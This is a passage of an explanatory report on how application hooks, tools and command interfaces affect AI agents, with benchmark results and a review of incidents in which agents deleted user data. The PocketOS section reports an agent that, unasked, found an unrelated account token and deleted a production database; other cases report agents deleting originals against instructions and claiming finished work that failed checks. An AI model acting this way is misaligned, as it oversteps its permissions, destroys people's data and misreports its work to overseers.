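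The best models no longer seem much less accurate with screens than with hooks, at least when both interfaces offer the same actions. There is less evidence that screens now match hooks on speed and cost. Aggarwal and Welleck compare only scores, and they expect that efficiency may still differ. In Bechard and colleagues' experiment, the web agent used more tokens than the terminal agent in 17 of 18 categories, including some where the web agent was more accurate.

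Commands will probably keep their advantage longest in tasks that involve many items. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tests phone agents on 45 such tasks, which include changing items in bulk, filtering them by several conditions and finding the largest few. All three command agents did better than all three screen agents and took about half as many steps. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose tasks that suit commands and gave the command agents much stronger models. But even a perfect screen agent has to scroll through a long list and open items one by one, while a command can process the whole list at once.

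## What makes a set of hooks easy for an agent to use?

Even when an application has a hook for every action, an agent may overlook the right one, need dozens of calls for a simple job or have no way to check the result. *A Decade in a Day* tested agents on old and new releases of the same applications to measure how much these problems matter.

### The same tasks in old and new software

Their benchmark, DeskIF-Bench, has 255 tasks in six desktop applications: the word processor Writer, the presentation program Impress, the drawing program Inkscape, the mapping program QGIS, the engineering design program FreeCAD, and Blender. For each task, a script opens the file that the agent saved and checks its contents. The researchers chose four releases of each application and kept the task, the model, the surrounding program and the checks the same for all four. They excluded tasks that one of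 the releases couldn't perform at all, so a newer release couldn't score higher just because it had an extra feature.

The agents wrote code that called the application's native programming interface, the functions it provides for scripts and plugins, instead of using the screen. Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each had three attempts at every task. A task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, so the scores are higher than a user would see from single attempts.

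The newest release beat the oldest in all 12 combinations of model and application, even though the developers had not made the changes between releases for agents. The gains were largest in QGIS, where DeepSeek's success rate rose from 41% to 69% and Haiku's from 33% to 65%. In Impress, DeepSeek's rose from 40% to 58% and Haiku's from 33% to 52%.

One of the QGIS tasks was to colour a map of countries by GDP, using intervals of a fixed width. In QGIS 3.10, the agent had to work out eleven classes and assemble them through a long series of poorly documented functions. QGIS 3.44 has an operation that needs only the width of the interval. In outline, the two methods look like this:

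```
QGIS 3.10:
  work out the limits of each of the 11 classes
  create a range for each class
  combine the ranges into a map style
  apply the style to the map

QGIS 3.44:
  create all the classes from one interval width
  apply the style to the map
```

The agent failed with the old release after 33 turns of its loop and 662,000 input tokens. The same agent succeeded with the new release after 11 turns and 36,000 tokens.

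Better design may be only part of the explanation. A model may also have learned the functions of recent releases better in training, and the researchers couldn't hold that constant. But when they read the agents' work, they found specific changes in the software that made tasks easier.

### Discoverability, granularity and observability

The researchers identify three properties that help agents. One is discoverability, which is how easily an agent can find out, while it works, which operations exist and how to call them. In FreeCAD 0.21, a designer who wants to reuse a measurement throughout a model has to store it in a named spreadsheet cell, where an agent may not look. FreeCAD 1.0 has a dedicated object for such measurements, so the agent can see them among the model's other objects. In QGIS, the function descriptions that agents can read grew by 20% on average between the oldest and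 newest releases.

Giving agents the manual doesn't have the same effect. The researchers gave four models the applications' official documentation and told them to consult it when they were unsure. Kimi K2.5 improved by 1.4 points, but the other three did slightly worse, including Claude Opus 4.6, which fell from 77.4% to 75.5%. The two models whose token use the researchers examined spent a larger share of their tokens on exploration.

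Granularity is how closely the operations match what users want to do. QGIS's toolbox grew from 272 operations to 440, and many of the new ones replace a series of smaller steps. Inkscape added an object for multi-page documents, so an agent can export all the pages together instead of one by one. This reduced one export task from 101 turns and 1.8 million input tokens to 30 turns and 119,000 tokens.

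The averages are less consistent than these examples. Agents spent fewer turns exploring the newest release than the oldest in only eight of the 12 combinations, and they also used fewer operations per task in eight. In QGIS, DeepSeek used slightly more operations with the newest release, although its success rate was 28 points higher. These averages cover only tasks that the model solved in all four releases, so they exclude any task it could solve only because of a new function. Discoverability and granularity are plausible reasons for the gains, but the comparison of releases doesn't test either separately.

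Observability is whether an agent can read back what it has changed. In QGIS, one function sets the angle of a fill pattern, but no matching function returns it, so the agent has to look for the angle inside the separate layers of the symbol. Some settings have no reading function in any of the four releases, so observability remained a weakness even in the newest software.

In 581 of the study's runs, the agent reported that it had finished, but the saved file failed the checks. The agent had checked something in 569 of these runs, and in 416 of those it had read the saved result independently and still missed the mistake. Being able to read the result helps only if the agent looks at the right part and understands what should be there.

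### Building commands from a running application

The researchers then built ANIS, a system that creates commands for an installed application without changing the application itself. It works in five steps:

1. **Collect candidates.** A program asks the running application what it can do. It gathers registered operations, such as Blender's operators, the methods and writable properties of the application's objects, and the items in the menus.
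2. **Filter them.** ANIS tries the candidates and keeps those that make a lasting change to the document or read its contents.
3. **Write and test a command.** A language model writes a call from the argument names, types and defaults that the application reports. ANIS runs the call, saves the document and opens it again. It keeps the command only if the change is still there.
4. **Add a reading command.** For each property that the agent can change, ANIS looks for a way to read it and makes this a command too.
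5. **Organise the commands.** ANIS groups them by the kind of object they act on, such as map layers. An agent can browse the groups or search short summaries, and it reads the full description only of the commands it needs.

The researchers call the results atomic commands, and one application can have thousands of them. Building a set for one application took 17 to 36 hours, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the code.

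ANIS adds larger commands, called goal-level commands, as agents use the application. If the same series of atomic commands appears in at least three requests, a model checks whether those requests shared a goal. If so, it names the series and turns the details that varied into arguments. ANIS tests the new command on a clean copy of the document before releasing it. In QGIS, for example, it combined five commands into one that creates a printable page and adds a map, legend, scale bar and title. If one step fails, the command stops and returns the error, but the earlier steps have already changed the document.

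### What the new commands achieved

To test ANIS, the researchers added the spreadsheet program Calc and the image editor GIMP, which they hadn't used while developing it. This brought the total to 368 tasks in eight applications. They compared ANIS with the native programming interfaces and with CLI-Anything, the project whose incomplete commands held agents back in Zhou and colleagues' desktop experiment:

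| Interface | Success, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Success, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tokens per task, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native programming interface | 68.5% | 61.4% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 15.8% | 67,000 |
| ANIS, atomic commands | 72.3% | 64.9% | 22,600 |
| ANIS with goal-level commands | 74.5% | 67.4% | 21,200 |

The atomic commands helped DeepSeek solve only about 14 more tasks out of 368, but they cut its token use by 73%.

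The further gain from goal-level commands is less certain because ANIS derived them from agents' earlier work on the same tasks. In a fairer test, ANIS derived the commands from 258 tasks and tried them on the other 110. The agent solved 67 tasks with the goal-level commands and 64 without them. In most of the applications, no series of commands recurred often enough to produce a goal-level command.

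Of the three properties, observability has the clearest evidence. In one test, the researchers told DeepSeek not to use the reading commands but left all the editing commands available. Its overall success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. In Calc it fell from 63.2% to 32.9%, while in GIMP, Impress and Inkscape it didn't change.

In one Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. With the reading commands, it looked up the chair's orientation, chose the right rotation and checked the saved scene. Without them, it turned the chair by 180 degrees and received a message that the command had succeeded, but the chair still faced sideways. A developer who writes a hook for setting a reminder in the notes application should therefore also write one for reading it.

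The native programming interface remained better in two applications. In FreeCAD, DeepSeek completed 96.8% of the tasks with it but only 77.4% with ANIS. In Blender, DeepSeek completed 54.3% with the native interface, 45.7% with atomic commands, and 51.4% when goal-level commands were added. Many operations in these programs depend on the current selection or editing mode. ANIS has trouble recreating these conditions in its tests, so it rejects some operations that would work. This can't be the full explanation, because ANIS lacked a necessary command in only two of the seven FreeCAD tasks that failed.

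Both models in the comparison are small by the standards of late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 77.4% of the tasks through the native programming interface, more than DeepSeek did with ANIS's best set of commands. A stronger model might therefore gain less accuracy from ANIS, though the researchers didn't test ANIS with Opus. Such a model would probably still save tokens, because it would have less to look up.

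### Missing commands

CLI-Anything did so badly mainly because it lacked commands. *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) describes how a coding agent studies the code behind an application's screen, finds its file format and any scripting functions, and builds a command-line tool around them. Its design rules are sensible and overlap with the three properties. An agent should be able to find the commands, use ones that match the application's concepts, and inspect the document with little effort after a change. The tools also return structured data, and the Blender tool can undo changes.

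But that Blender tool has only 53 public commands, while Blender has around 2,000 operators. DeepSeek completed three of the 35 Blender tasks with the CLI-Anything tool generated for *A Decade in a Day*. Missing commands accounted for 98.7% of the failures across all the applications. ANIS provided more than 20 times as many commands.

This supports the idea of parity. An agent can often make up for a clumsy hook with a few extra calls, so a developer with limited time should probably cover the actions users need before improving existing hooks.

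But the result doesn't mean that every action should have a hook. The benchmark gives no credit for withholding a dangerous action, and ANIS looks for changes that survive saving, which can include deletions. Someone would need to review ANIS's commands before giving them to an agent. DeskIF-Bench also excludes tasks such as zooming or placing the cursor in a paragraph, because they leave nothing to check in the saved file, so it doesn't test the hooks for reading and controlling the screen that parity also requires.

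### What happens when there are too many hooks

Covering every action can also use up much of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, because the surrounding program normally sends every hook's definition with each request. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five MCP servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything. At PayPal, the definitions of all the tools took up 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token context window, according to *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026).

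A long list of tools also makes it harder for an agent to choose the right one. In one test in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model selected the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15, but only 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. Earlier studies cited in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) found that similar tools make the choice even harder. For example, a model can easily confuse `notification-send-user` with `notification-send-channel`. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude's choices become much less accurate once the list exceeds 30 to 50 tools.

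One solution is to load definitions on demand. Suppose the notes application has 200 hooks. The developer keeps the three to five most commonly used ones loaded and marks the rest as deferred, so the model starts with only those and a search tool. If the user wants to cancel a reminder, the model searches for "reminder". The search returns the full definitions of the few best matches, and the model calls `cancel_reminder`.

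In Anthropic's internal tests, on-demand loading reduced token use by 85%. It also raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Anthropic sells this feature, but others report similar savings. *Toollery* (2026) describes a system that shows the model a short list of candidates from more than 440 tools. The system reduced the input from at least 57,000 tokens to at most about 2,000, and the model chose tools about as accurately as before.

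The search can also miss the right hook. If the user asks to "put away" some notes and the model searches for those words, it won't find a hook whose name and description mention only archiving. Good names and descriptions therefore matter more when the model can't see the whole list. Anthropic recommends naming a hook `search_customer_orders` and describing its filters and results, rather than using a vague name such as `query_db_orders`.

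An application's developer can't always control how an agent loads the hooks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code and Codex can both defer tools, which means loading their definitions only when they're needed. Another agent, Hermes, defers tools only when their definitions would fill more than 10% of the context window. But in the experiment in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Claude Code and Codex sent all 44 definitions from GitHub's MCP server with every request. The two papers may differ because the agents' versions or settings were different. Hermes sent seven definitions, including one for looking up the server's tools and one for calling them. It used about a third as many tokens as the agents that sent everything, but only four Hermes runs were completed for this comparison.

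### Small hooks or large ones?

A developer can also shorten the list by making each hook do more, but this involves a trade-off. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) studied it in coding agents. Three models tried to fix each of 65 software bugs ten times with each of six sets of tools, for a total of 11,700 runs. The basic set contained only a shell. Another added small tools for searching, viewing and editing files, all of which the shell could already do.

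Each model's overall success rate was similar with all six sets, but the small tools made success more consistent. With the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, the estimated chance that nine attempts at a bug would all succeed rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 25.2% to 28.3%. The small tools probably helped by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, which weaker models produce more often.

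The small tools increased token use for the two stronger models, Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. These models often combined several steps in one shell command, but with the small tools they took the steps separately. In another of the six designs, the agent wrote Python code instead of calling tools. It achieved similar success rates with up to 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens.

A larger hook is worthwhile only if users often want the same combination of steps. Otherwise agents may ignore it, as they ignored many of the overly specific tools in Lou and colleagues' experiment. ANIS reduces this risk by waiting until a series of steps has appeared in three requests before combining them. In the notes application, letting `archive_note` accept a list of notes would be safer than adding a hook called `archive_old_travel_notes`.

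A hook can also be general without being large, like the single API function in Bechard and colleagues' experiment. This function keeps the list of hooks short and covers every action, but the model must already know the API or learn it. The owner also can no longer withhold an action by leaving out its hook, and must instead restrict it through the agent's credentials or on the server.

### Letting the agent write code that calls hooks

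An agent can keep small hooks and still avoid a long series of calls by writing a program that uses them. In the notes application, one short program can replace the thirteen calls needed to find twelve notes and archive them one at a time:

```
notes = search_notes(tag="2025")
archived = []
for note in notes:
    archive_note(note_id=note["id"])
    archived.append(note["title"])
print(archived)
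```

The surrounding program runs this code in an isolated environment, where the hooks are available as ordinary functions. The search results stay there, and the model receives only the titles that the last line prints.

The saving is greater when the hooks return a lot of data. Anthropic gives the example of finding which of 20 employees have exceeded their travel budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model receives more than 2,000 expense items and has to add them up, whereas with code it receives only the names of the two or three people who overspent. Using code reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297.

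*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary calls with code on tasks that involved one, two or three MCP servers. Code reduced tokens, time and turns with every model tested. Ordinary calls often took dozens of turns, while code usually needed one or two. Three language-model judges rated the results similar in quality in most cases.

Code did worse than ordinary calls on some of the three-server tasks, often because the program left out a condition that the agent would have noticed if it had worked step by step. Ordinary calls also did better when the agent had to judge each result before deciding what to do next, as in some Wikipedia and Reddit tasks. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, all from April 2025 or earlier. Newer models write much better code, so they would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

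The method also makes mistakes more serious. If the search in the notes example returns the wrong notes, the program archives all of them before the model sees their titles. An agent that expects this can print the list first and archive the notes in a second program. Felendler and colleagues show that the method also gives attackers more opportunities, because text returned by a hook can influence the code the agent runs next.

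### Does it matter whether a hook is a tool or a command?

To compare MCP and the command line fairly, the researchers behind *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* began with a single list of actions and presented each one either as an MCP tool or as a typed command. For the notes application, the two forms could look like this:

```
MCP:           archive_note  {"note_id": "118"}
Command line:  notes archive 118
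```

Whichever form the model used, the researchers' program translated it into the same internal action and ran the same code. They tested six models in three simulated environments, which involved household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each cell in the table gives the score with commands first and the score with MCP second, out of 100:

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
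|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44.8 / 41.8 | 58.3 / 64.1 | 41.0 / 37.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.8 / 35.1 | 59.5 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 53.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.7 / 20.1 | 59.5 / 64.4 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 73.9 / 78.4 | 61.6 / 65.7 | 61.3 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.3 / 95.5 | 83.0 / 83.5 | 77.5 / 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.7 / 67.2 | 84.5 / 83.3 | 51.2 / 54.0 |

Commands scored higher in ten of the 18 combinations and MCP in eight. Even for the same model, the better form could change with the environment. Qwen3 14B, for example, did far better with commands on household chores but somewhat better with MCP in the shop.

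The form affected more than the wording of the calls. The researchers compared 2,004 pairs of runs that started from the same point but used different forms. The two runs diverged in 94.3% of pairs, usually early on, and most often the model chose a different action. This figure includes differences that didn't affect the outcome, and two runs with the same form can also diverge.

All six models are small or dated. Four have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the best scores in two of the three environments, and its scores never differed by more than four points between the forms. A frontier model's scores might differ even less, but the researchers didn't test one.

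They also found a way to reduce errors in either form. The program first has the model choose an action and its arguments, then write the call. If the call is malformed, the model rewrites it without changing the choice. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the score in all six combinations of form and environment, by 0.8 to 9.0 points.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. In 13 cases, the same model and coding agent completed the study's only task, a six-step job on GitHub, through both MCP and the command line. In nine of those cases, the difference in token use was no larger than the variation between repeated identical runs. The choice of coding agent had a more reliable effect. The median number of tokens per completed run ranged from 14,660 to 288,808, depending on the agent.

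Agents also don't always use the hooks they have. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers connected GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs but left the agents other ways to reach GitHub. In six runs, the agents used only the MCP tools. In another six, they completed the task through the shell without calling an MCP tool. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference. Removing the credentials they needed for the other routes worked better.

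## What has happened when agents deleted user data?

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent called a function in the API of Railway, which hosted the database. PocketOS' founder and Railway published accounts that agree on the main steps but disagree about who was at fault. Press reports have also blamed agents for later losses, but there is less evidence for those.

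### How an agent deleted the PocketOS database

On Friday 24 April, the agent was working in PocketOS' staging environment, a copy of the service that developers use for testing. It ran in Cursor, a programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

1. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch.
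2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk that Railway attaches to a service. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would give it access to Railway's API and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent a deletion request with this token. The volume held the production database, which PocketOS' customers were using, and Railway's server deleted it.

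The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. The central part of the request was this:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's API uses a query language called GraphQL, in which a mutation is a call that changes data. The agent sent the request from a shell with `curl`, a common program for making web requests. Nobody had offered the agent this Railway action hook as a tool, but it needed only a shell and a valid token to use it.

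The request contains a volume's identifier but not the name of an environment. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but the model wrote it after the event, so it may not describe what led to the call. The explanation is still plausible, because a person reading the request couldn't tell which environment it would affect either.

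### An undo that only the dashboard offered

Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours and let users restore them. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API deleted them immediately and offered no undo. Railway had built the safeguard into the dashboard and not into the delete action itself, like the developer of the notes application who only greys out the Archive button.

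The request also affected the volume's backups. It triggered a cascading deletion, which removes an item together with the records that depend on it, and Railway's system treated the backups as dependent on the volume. Crane could no longer find a recent backup, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. He had good reason to fear that the recent backups were gone, because Railway's documentation included the warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

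He restored that copy and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. People were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Some of PocketOS' newer customers had disappeared from the database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them. When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

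Railway then recovered all of the data. Abdelwahab explains that the cascade had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used. Crane was wrong to think that three months of data were permanently lost, but a backup that only Railway's engineers could reach didn't help a rental firm on Saturday morning.

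### Four kinds of access

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. He says that Railway never warned him the same token could delete volumes, and that "every token is effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited access. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, from the broadest to the narrowest:

| Kind of access | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all workspaces |
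| Workspace token | One workspace, for example a team's |
| Project token | One project, or a single environment within it |
| OAuth | The specific permissions that a user grants to an outside application |

The agent had found an account token. Crane was therefore wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens, and a token limited to the staging environment would have protected the production database.

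But such a token might not have worked for managing the domains. If they belonged to the live service, the token had to cover the production environment. Abdelwahab defines the three kinds of token by the resources they reach, not by the actions they allow, so a production token for managing domains might still have been able to delete a volume. He also concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

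### What Railway changed

Railway now delays volume deletions made through the API by 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288*. It also delays deleting the backups. Abdelwahab says the company plans to review how it presents the different tokens.

A 48-hour delay would have been more than enough for PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It offers less protection for data that people seldom look at. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume on a Friday evening, the owner may not notice until Monday, when it is too late to restore it.

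Railway had other safeguards at the time, but they didn't cover this call. Dashboard users could review a set of changes before applying them. A feature called Guardrails let administrators turn off certain actions for other workspace members, but its only two policies concerned public domains and network connections.

Railway also has an MCP server, where users sign in through the browser and choose which projects an agent can access. The tokens are short-lived, and users don't have to store them on disk. Abdelwahab overstates the protection when writing that, because the server offers a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". An agent that also has a shell and finds an old token in a file can bypass the server and send the same request the PocketOS agent sent.

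### Should the API have asked for confirmation?

Crane's main complaint about Railway is that no safeguard prevented the request from deleting the data. The API didn't require the caller to type the volume's name, and it gave no warning that the volume held production data.

Programmers commonly reply that an API shouldn't ask for confirmation, because often nobody is at the keyboard when a program calls it, and a program that acts for a person should ask that person first. Abdelwahab similarly says that when a caller proves its identity and requests a change, Railway's API makes the change. Customers' automated scripts rely on this. A script that deletes old test volumes every night, for example, would stop working if it had to wait for someone to type a name.

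A typed confirmation would also do little to stop an agent, which could look up the volume's name and send it. At best, the lookup might have shown the agent that it had the wrong volume. Crane anticipates this and asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message or an email to the owner. That is reasonable for irreversible deletions but would be a nuisance for routine ones. A delay before permanent deletion protects the data without interrupting scripts.

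The reply also assumes that the calling program was built to ask the user first, but here that program was `curl`, which sends whatever it receives. Cursor could have asked the user before running the command, and Crane quotes its documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands that might "alter or destroy production environments". He also reports that a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug in December 2025, after an agent deleted files and shut down programs that were running, even though the user had told it not to run anything.

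The agent's written instructions didn't prevent the deletion either. One rule was never to run destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly asked. Git is a program for keeping a project's history, so the rule's wording didn't strictly cover a Railway volume, although its purpose was clear. Crane concludes that the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits, much as Every did about irreversible actions.

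He is right about that, but his post puts nearly all the blame on Cursor and Railway. PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, and its only recent backups were with the same company as the database. Railway's fault is more clearly one of hook design. The company had already decided that people needed 48 hours to reverse this deletion, but it didn't allow that time when the deletion was made through its API.

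### How a link led to 48,000 files

In September 2026, an agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 files from a developer's computer. The developer had asked it to repair software for analysing old stock-options data, and it deleted the files while rebuilding a test environment, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Riley Cross's *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code and adds that the developer had told it to modify only the copy and leave the original alone.

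The cause was a Windows junction, an entry that looks like a folder but points to a folder somewhere else. In a simplified version, the files could have looked like this:

```
C:\project\prices\        the original files
C:\test-copy\settings\    an ordinary folder
C:\test-copy\prices\      a junction to C:\project\prices\
```

Suppose the agent empties `C:\test-copy` to rebuild it. If it removes only the junction itself, the original files remain, but if it treats the junction as an ordinary folder and deletes everything inside, it deletes the originals. An agent can make this mistake while trying to follow the instruction, because every path it uses begins with `C:\test-copy`.

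Cross says the deletion took 103 seconds. It also damaged the project's Git history beyond recovery. Git normally keeps a project's history on the same computer as the files, so it protects against a bad edit but not against the loss of the whole folder. Other developers criticised the owner for not keeping a copy elsewhere.

The evidence is second-hand. SC Media UK summarises a TechRadar article, and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified the story. Neither report includes the command the agent ran. The agent must have deleted the files with a shell command or a script rather than through an application's hook, so a better hook wouldn't have prevented the loss.

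### Did an agent delete a television season?

The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported in October 2026 that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, a month before its premiere. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edit, and that the agent had deleted the whole project, many hundreds of days of work (summarised in Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it didn't know of any involvement by AI.

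Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the series by mistake, with no AI involved. Its programme director said a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could re-edit the series, but TV4 had to postpone the premiere until 2027.

The broadcaster commissioned the series, so it isn't a neutral investigator. Still, its finding is on the record, while the claim that an agent deleted the edit rests on anonymous sources. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that no report explains what the agent was supposed to be doing on the server. Without better evidence, this case shouldn't count as a deletion by an agent, and it offers no evidence about hooks.

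### A professor's syllabus and lecture notes

In early November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, Claude deleted "a year of con law lecture notes and my ...", according to his post, which PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) reproduces.

Baude also published a screenshot of Claude's message to him. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude reported the deletion before Baude had noticed it. Claude had found one wrong page reference but hadn't edited the notes. It asked whether he could restore the deleted files through Dropbox, an online storage service, or wanted it to try.

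Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, which keeps deleted files and earlier versions on its servers for a time and lets users restore them. Syncing alone wouldn't have saved the files, because when a user deletes a file on one device, Dropbox normally deletes it from their other devices too.

This case is better established than the Windows junction case because Baude described it under his own name and showed the agent's message. The technical cause remains unknown. Cross notes that nobody has disclosed which Claude model Baude was using or how it reached his files. The agent probably used a shell command or direct file access, since the deleted files were ordinary documents in a folder. No report mentions an application's hook.

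### The cases side by side

| Case | What the user asked for | What authority the agent held | How it deleted the data | What failed to stop it | What made recovery possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April | Routine work in the staging environment | A shell and a token for the entire Railway account | Railway's `volumeDelete` hook, called from the shell | Written rules, Cursor's guardrails and an API without an undo | Copies that Railway's staff could reach |
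| 48,000 files, September (unverified) | Changes to a test copy only | Permission to delete both the copy and the original | A shell command or script | The instruction to leave the original alone | No recovery reported; the Git history was lost too |
| Television season, October (TV4 denies that AI was involved) | Unknown | Access to the server, according to anonymous sources | Unknown | Unknown; the backup also failed | Raw footage, from which editors could cut the series again |
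| Baude's files, November | New page numbers in old lecture notes | Permission to delete other files, including the current syllabus | Probably a shell command or direct file access | Nothing confined the agent to the old notes | Deleted files that Dropbox had kept |

Only the PocketOS agent is known to have used an application's hook. Better hook design would have solved only part of the problem in that case, because the agent also needed a shell and a token that someone had left within its reach.

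In the other two cases where an agent probably deleted the files, replacing general access with narrow hooks might have helped. If Baude's agent had had only two hooks, one to read a document and one to change its page references, it could have put wrong numbers in his notes but couldn't have deleted his syllabus. This works only if the agent has no shell or other file access.

The cases also show that a backup has to survive whatever destroys the original. Dropbox's copies and at least one of Railway's survived, but the Git history on the developer's computer didn't. Crane makes the same argument about Railway's ordinary backups, which he says Railway stored in the volume they were meant to protect.

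### Why incident reports can't give a rate

To know how often agents delete data by mistake, someone would need two numbers:

```
rate = mistaken deletions / tasks in which an agent could have deleted data
```

Incident reports don't include the number of tasks in which an agent could have deleted something important, so we can't use them to calculate how often agents make this mistake. A thousand mistaken deletions would be one in every thousand such tasks if agents had carried out a million of them, but one in a million if they had carried out a billion. AI companies may know roughly how many tasks their agents perform, but they may not know how many carried this risk.

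The first number is also uncertain, because most people who restore a file from Dropbox don't tell the press, and a company that loses customer data has good reason to keep quiet. Public cases tend to involve a large loss, a well-known victim or a quotable apology from the agent. For example, Tom's Hardware included part of Claude's apology in the headline of its story *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire*.

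A count of articles can also be too high. Tom's Hardware, PC Format, IT之家 and Cross all covered Baude's files, so someone counting articles would record one incident as four. They would also have added the television series on 14 October and kept it in the count if they missed TV4's later finding. A rise in the number of reports might mean that agents have become more prone to mistakes, or only that more people use them and more journalists look for such stories.

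People also delete files by accident, so even a reliable rate of accidental deletion by agents would need to be compared with the rate for people doing the same work. A developer can get a more useful figure by testing an agent on a disposable copy of the application's data. If the agent attempts the same 50 tasks 20 times each, the developer has 1,000 runs and can compare the data before and after each one. The result applies only to that agent, those tasks and those permissions, but it includes mistakes that nobody would have reported.

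## How do an agent's edits corrupt or overwrite a document?

An agent can damage a document without deleting it, for example by changing one amount in a ledger or replacing a colleague's new paragraph with an older one. A user will eventually notice a missing file but may not notice this kind of damage, because the document still opens and looks complete. The wrong amount is the model's mistake, but the colleague's paragraph can disappear even if the model makes its own edit correctly, because it was working from an old copy.

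### Edits that should cancel out

To find accidental damage, a tester normally has to know exactly what the document should look like after each edit. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by asking a model to make each edit and then reverse it. If the model does both correctly, the result matches the original.

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from Microsoft Research, has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and sheet music. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, about seven editing tasks on average, and some related files that the model doesn't need.

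One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the split, it merged the files back into one ledger in date order. These two interactions make one round trip. The researchers ran ten round trips, each starting from the result of the last, for a total of 20 interactions.

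After each round trip, a program written for that field compares the document with the original. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't affect the score, but writing 800 g lowers it considerably.

### What the models lost

All 19 models damaged the documents. The table shows six of them, with scores as a percentage of a perfect match:

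| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was about 50%. Short tests can be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart at the end.

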